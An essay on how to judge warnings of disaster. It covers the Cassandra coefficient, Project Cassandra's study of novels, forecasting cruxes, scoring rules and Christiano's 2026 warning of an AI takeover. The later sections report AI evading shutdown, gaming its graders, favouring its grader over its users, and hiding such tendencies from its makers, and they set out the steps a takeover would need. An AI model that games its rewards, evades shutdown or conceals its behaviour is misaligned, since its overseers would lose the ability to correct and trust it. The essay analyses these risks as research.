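In an article for the technology site GeekWire, Clarke and Eddy asked whether Yudkowsky was "a modern-day Cassandra". He fits Clarke's description only in part. He clearly feels responsible for giving the warning, but he argues mostly from theory, and the article calls him divisive. He had also predicted earlier that nanotechnology would cause human extinction. Clarke and Eddy may have been right to take him seriously, but they must have relied on something besides Clarke's description.

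In his Bayesian Investor review of *Warnings*, the investor Peter McCluskey suspected that Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy were better than average at choosing warnings to investigate but had not managed to explain how they did it. He applied their method for assessing warnings, the "Cassandra coefficient", to the warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. He rated the person giving the warning high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low. He concluded that the method would have given a correct warning a fairly low priority.

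McCluskey then started considering other cases, including al-Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s, the shortage of internet addresses and the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide, a joke name for water. He answered each with "maybe". As an investor, he ignores most people who warn that a company is about to fail, because thousands of them are equally competent and the correct warnings look too much like the mistaken ones.

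A "maybe" can still be useful if someone then investigates. In The Pennsylvania Gazette, Clarke proposed a National Warning Office, which would report to the American president and look for possible disasters that no other department was dealing with. McCluskey thought it cheap enough to try, though he doubted it would make much difference. The office could tolerate many false positives if checking them cost little.

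### Reading novels for signs of war

Another group named after Cassandra looked for warnings in fiction itself. Jürgen Wertheimer, a professor of comparative literature at Tübingen, thought that novels reflect social tensions years before those tensions turn violent, and he persuaded the German defence ministry to fund Project Cassandra (Oltermann, 2021, *At first I thought, this is crazy*, the Guardian).

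His small team soon discovered that there were too many novels, in too many languages they could not read. One member skimmed no more than 30 in the whole project. They decided to study how people had received the books, and asked writers such as the Nigerian novelist Wole Soyinka for help. They rated each book on nine indicators:

- how widely its theme reached
- censorship of the book
- censorship of the author
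- the response in the media
- scandals about the book
- scandals about the author
- prizes for the book
- prizes for the author
- the way it told its story

Each of the nine indicators was worth between −1 and 3 points, so the highest possible total was 27. One novel about the Yugoslav wars, written without clear heroes or villains, scored 12. The highest score among 300 books was 25, for the Algerian writer Boualem Sansal's *2084*, a novel about an Islamist dictatorship.

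The project tried to use books as evidence about the people who write, ban and reward them, so its method does not depend on whether a plot will come true. A government that bans a novel reveals something about itself, however fanciful the story. Yudkowsky had objected that the events in a film are evidence mainly about screenwriters, and this is the kind of evidence the project sought.

The checks on the project's accuracy were weak. In its pilot study, the team had to show how someone could have predicted the Kosovo war and the rise of the Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram, after both had happened. For Kosovo, Wertheimer pointed to a scandal over a play in 1983, the expulsion of non-Serbian writers from a Serbian association in 1986, and a later absence of stories about friendship between Serbs and Albanians. These may have been real signs, but he already knew that war had followed when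 he looked for them. The Global Ethic Institute, which hosted the project, lists four early test cases, all in places known for conflict. Without cases that stayed peaceful, nobody can tell how often the same signs appear and no war follows.

Algeria looks like a better success, though the high scores of the Algerian novels can hardly have predicted the mass protests that began in February 2019 and brought down the president. The man who was to turn the team's literary judgements into numbers joined in September 2019, seven months after the protests began. The team had taken an interest in Algeria earlier, when many observers considered it stable. According to Oltermann, it had identified the country two years before the protests, but Wertheimer hired his researchers only in the summer of 2017, less than two years before the protests.

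The best evidence comes from the Caucasus. Late in 2019 Wertheimer reported to the ministry that Azerbaijan had supplied Georgian libraries with anti-Armenian books, which he saw as a sign that it was stepping up propaganda. About a year later Azerbaijan and Armenia fought a six-week war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which 6,000 people died. The warning came before the war, but the two sides had been fighting over the territory on and off since the late 1980s, so the base rate of conflict was high. As Oltermann describes it, the warning also included no date or probability.

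A fair test would score books from many countries and count the false alarms. Suppose that 5 countries in 100 are heading for violence, and that novels score highly in 80 per cent of those 5 and 20 per cent of the other 95. That gives 4 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so a country whose novels score highly has about a 17 per cent chance of violence. That might justify sending more diplomats, but it would not justify announcing that war is coming.

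Wertheimer's team at Project Cassandra has described its aims in very different ways. The team writes on its website that "Literature is not clairvoyance" and that it shows possibilities rather than predicting events. In *Das Cassandra-Projekt*, Wertheimer (2024) claims that a quick look at the project's map of conflicts and emotions shows whether a violent national revolution is imminent or the coming demonstrations will fade away. He also writes that revolutionary forces in Algeria could break out at a suitable moment. The website's description and the remark about Algeria are too vague to be refuted. Supporting the claim about the map would require a full record of forecasts.

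The ministry never paid for such a record. One official said anonymously that the project had done better than a rival pilot based on data, and the ministry extended the project's funding. In the summer of 2020 the team's findings met the formal requirements for the next stage, but the ministry ended the project that winter. People involved blamed the cost of the pandemic and the transfer of a supportive officer to Moscow, so the cancellation is not evidence that the method failed.

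### Questions that would change people's minds

The participants in the 2023 study instead looked for *cruxes*, which are near-term questions whose answers would most change someone's estimate of a distant risk. Nearly all of their cruxes will have answers by 2030, seventy years before the end of the period covered by the catastrophe forecast.

Suppose someone puts the risk at 10 per cent, and thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that by 2030 an AI system will evade its makers' attempts to switch it off. If this happens, they would raise their estimate to 25 per cent, and if it doesn't, they would lower it to 5 per cent. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, must equal their present estimate:

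0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 6.25% + 3.75% = 10%

If the average were 15 per cent, they would already have a reason to raise their estimate. A rise from 10 to 25 per cent triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3, so this person must think the event is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not (a likelihood ratio of 3).

A crux is useful only if either outcome is reasonably likely and the answer matters. The table shows each group's median answers to some of the study's questions. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they may not average out as they do in the example.

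| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (worried, sceptics) | Worried group's risk estimate if it happens, if not | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.1% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
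| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.1% |

The question about METR brought the groups closer together than any other, but the effect was small. Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that reduction would come if METR found nothing, because the worried participants would then become slightly less worried. If METR did find these abilities, the pair would end up further apart, because the worried member would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. Some worried participants, however, thought such a finding would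 be reassuring because it would show that the tests worked.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. It would matter most to the sceptics if superforecasters became worried, and to the concerned group if safety researchers became less worried. This is reasonable if those people would change their minds only because of new evidence. But the question does not identify what that evidence might be, and it will not help if everyone is waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

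People were also unsure how they would react to events. The worried participants were asked to estimate the risk if two AI disasters with rising death tolls happened. When they had about ten minutes to answer, their median estimate was 37 per cent. When they had about an hour for a very similar question, it was 17 per cent, lower than their estimate without any disasters. Presumably some thought early disasters would frighten governments into action.

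Most of the cruxes remain open. The condition about METR requires AI to evade being switched off outside a test, and no system has yet evaded its makers in this way. The condition about mathematics appears to have been met in November 2026 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain proof-checking software, certified as correct. Neither side of the dispute had thought this likely by 2030, but both had said it would barely change their estimates, so it was a poor crux and hardly matters to the dispute.

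*The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting* praises the study but objects that readers can't use its cruxes to improve their own understanding of the world. It also quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, who wanted deep research into specific topics rather than shallow guesses. This is a fair criticism of a table like the one above, which shows how much people would change their forecasts but not why. Better questions may help. In a later project, the institute interviewed experts to find such questions, and eight superforecasters' answers implied that the resulting questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites.

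### Writing forecasts down and scoring them

Cruxes work only if people record their answers before the event. A useful record includes the exact wording, the probability, the deadline and who will decide the result. It guards against false memories and prevents admirers from counting only the successes. The Brier score, on which lower is better, can then measure how accurate the forecasts were.

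The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards people for giving their honest opinion. Suppose someone believes an event is 30 per cent likely. If they say 30 per cent, their expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If they say 10 per cent to sound calm, or 50 per cent to sound alarmed, it rises to 0.25. A commentator who wants attention has an incentive to exaggerate, because a bold warning can make their reputation if it comes true and is soon forgotten if it fails.

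Judging a person who gives warnings requires many forecasts. Someone who warns of 20 independent harms, and gives each a 10 per cent chance, should expect two of them to happen. But there is a 12 per cent chance that none will (0.9 to the power of 20), so even an honest and well-informed forecaster could look like an alarmist.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts that give an event a very small chance. If a catastrophe happened, someone who had given it a 0.12 per cent chance would score 0.998. One of the sceptics initially gave a chance of one in a billion, which would score almost exactly 1, although the first forecaster thought the event more than a million times as likely. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used logarithmic measures, which give such differences much more weight.

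*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends another method, reciprocal scoring, for forecasts whose outcomes won't be known for decades. Top forecasters try to predict each other's judgements, so they can be scored straight away, and they have a reason to think carefully if they expect the others to do so. But the method can't detect a mistake that they all share. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and one who predicted the others' estimates perfectly would have repeated that error.

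### Replaying the past

Researchers can also test a forecaster on questions that already have answers, provided the forecaster does not know them. This is nearly impossible with well-informed people but seems easy with a language model. For instance, researchers can take a model whose training data ended in 2023, show it only articles from before 2024 and ask it what will happen in 2024. They can then score thousands of forecasts in an afternoon. If this method worked, a model could also judge old warnings without hindsight.

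Knowledge of the outcome can leak into tests of how well language models forecast past events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that such leaks make good results hard to trust. A model may have been trained on later text than its makers report. A search engine restricted to old pages may return one that somebody has since updated, or rank pages by what later became important.

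The questions can also give away their answers. Suppose that in 2026 someone asks a model to imagine it is 2024 and predict whether a company will go bankrupt before 2030. If the answer is already known in 2026, it must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2030. A model could work this out without knowing anything about the company.

Even a few leaked answers can make a model look skilled at forecasting. A model that gives a probability of 50 per cent for every question has a Brier score of 0.25. If the answers to a fifth of the questions leak and the model gets those exactly right, its score improves to 0.20, even though it is no better at predicting the future.

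The safest test uses questions that nobody can answer yet, but researchers then have to wait for the answers, which is what they were trying to avoid. For an old story such as *The Machine Stops*, they could also use a model trained only on writing from before 1909 to estimate how likely each part was to come true. The model's makers would have to remove every modern introduction and footnote from the old books, and somebody would still have to choose which parts of the story to ask about, probably with the internet in mind.

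### Waiting for an alarm

Cruxes and recorded forecasts both depend on people recognising important evidence when it comes. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that people would not agree on which evidence was important. He began with an experiment from the 1960s by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of the people who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent did so when two actors in the room ignored it. People seem to have taken the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

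Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. Everyone knows that the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for getting up. He predicted that no such signal would come before AI matched human abilities in general. After each advance, some respected people would still say the danger was decades away, and anyone who acted would risk looking odd.

He also argued that experts often cannot tell how close a breakthrough is, even when they are about to make it themselves. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium was only a remote possibility, and in 1942 he built the first reactor. Like any list of failed predictions, these examples leave out the many experts who were right that something was far off. They show that a breakthrough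 can be two years away when an expert thinks it is decades away, but not how often this happens.

Yudkowsky's other example is harder to dismiss. At a conference, he asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one predicted that AI's scores on a test of working out what pronouns refer to would not rise from 50 or 60 per cent to 80 or 90 per cent in that time. Scores reached about 90 per cent in 2019, so the expert was either just right or only slightly wrong. The panel's hesitation matters more than the accuracy of this prediction, because its members had been much more confident that human-level AI was far away.

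Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that people often deal with dangers that have no alarm, and that ordinary evidence and discussion can gradually make concern respectable. Governments limited the gases that damage the ozone layer, for instance, without any signal that everyone recognised at once. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement made it much less embarrassing to worry about that risk, which is a large part of what Yudkowsky said an alarm does.

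But the signatories did not agree on what to do, and the companies kept building more capable systems. Yudkowsky was partly right, because no event has convinced nearly everyone that it is time to act, even though concern about AI has become respectable.

His argument does not show that the danger is real. There would also be no alarm if AI were harmless, so the absence of one is not evidence for or against him. His argument also does not show that assessment is impossible, because people who disagree about when to act can still measure signs of danger. The practical lesson is to decide in advance what would count as an alarm. The question about METR was an attempt to do this, but the participants disagreed about what a positive result would mean.

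### A warning from November 2026

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, is one of the five researchers in the crux about safety experts. In November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

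Christiano's warning is easier to check than most because it has a deadline, November 2029. But "high risk" could mean 10 per cent or 60 per cent, and people may disagree about what counts as a takeover. The probability he meant affects how much anyone could learn by waiting. If there is no takeover by the deadline, that outcome would favour a forecast of 0.1 per cent over Christiano's by a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 if he meant 10 per cent, and about 2.5 if he meant 60 per cent. Neither ratio would be enough to show that he had been foolish.

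Paul Christiano does well on the parts of the Cassandra coefficient that assess the person giving the warning. He is a recognised expert on the training methods he is worried about. He has warned of the same danger before, but he gave numbers. *My views on "doom"* (2023) put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. That estimate had no deadline, so it has not been proved wrong and does not count against him the way Yudkowsky's early predictions about nanotechnology count against Yudkowsky. The other parts of the coefficient mostly suggest that the warning will be hard to act on, because a takeover has never happened and no single official could prevent one.

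Christiano's record includes at least one useful forecast. In 2022 he publicly gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. This is only one question, but Christiano expected too little of AI, so the result gives no reason to think that he habitually exaggerates its progress.

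The first part of his reasoning is well supported by the experiment in which OpenAI's o3 came to favour its grader over its users and developers, although that training run left out the usual safety training. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under control. Hinton's agreement adds some weight, but less than an independent warning would, because both men have seen much of the same evidence.

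A takeover requires several steps beyond a model gaming its scores. The tendency has to survive the training meant to remove it, models have to become able to act against their makers on a large scale, and people have to fail to notice or stop them in time. There is much less evidence for these steps than for the gaming itself. Three years is a short time for all of them to happen, although faster AI research could shorten the time needed. The public evidence gives good reason to take the mechanism seriously, but much less reason to accept that the risk by 2029 is high.

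More evidence could arrive well before 2029. Christiano's warning would gain support if the tendency to please the grader persisted in models that had gone through full safety training, and grew stronger in more capable ones. Evidence that models were hiding the tendency from their makers would support the warning much more strongly. If developers could remove the tendency, and outside testers confirmed that it did not return in new situations, his estimate should fall. Christiano could make this easier to judge by saying now what number he means by "high", and how far each of these results would change it.
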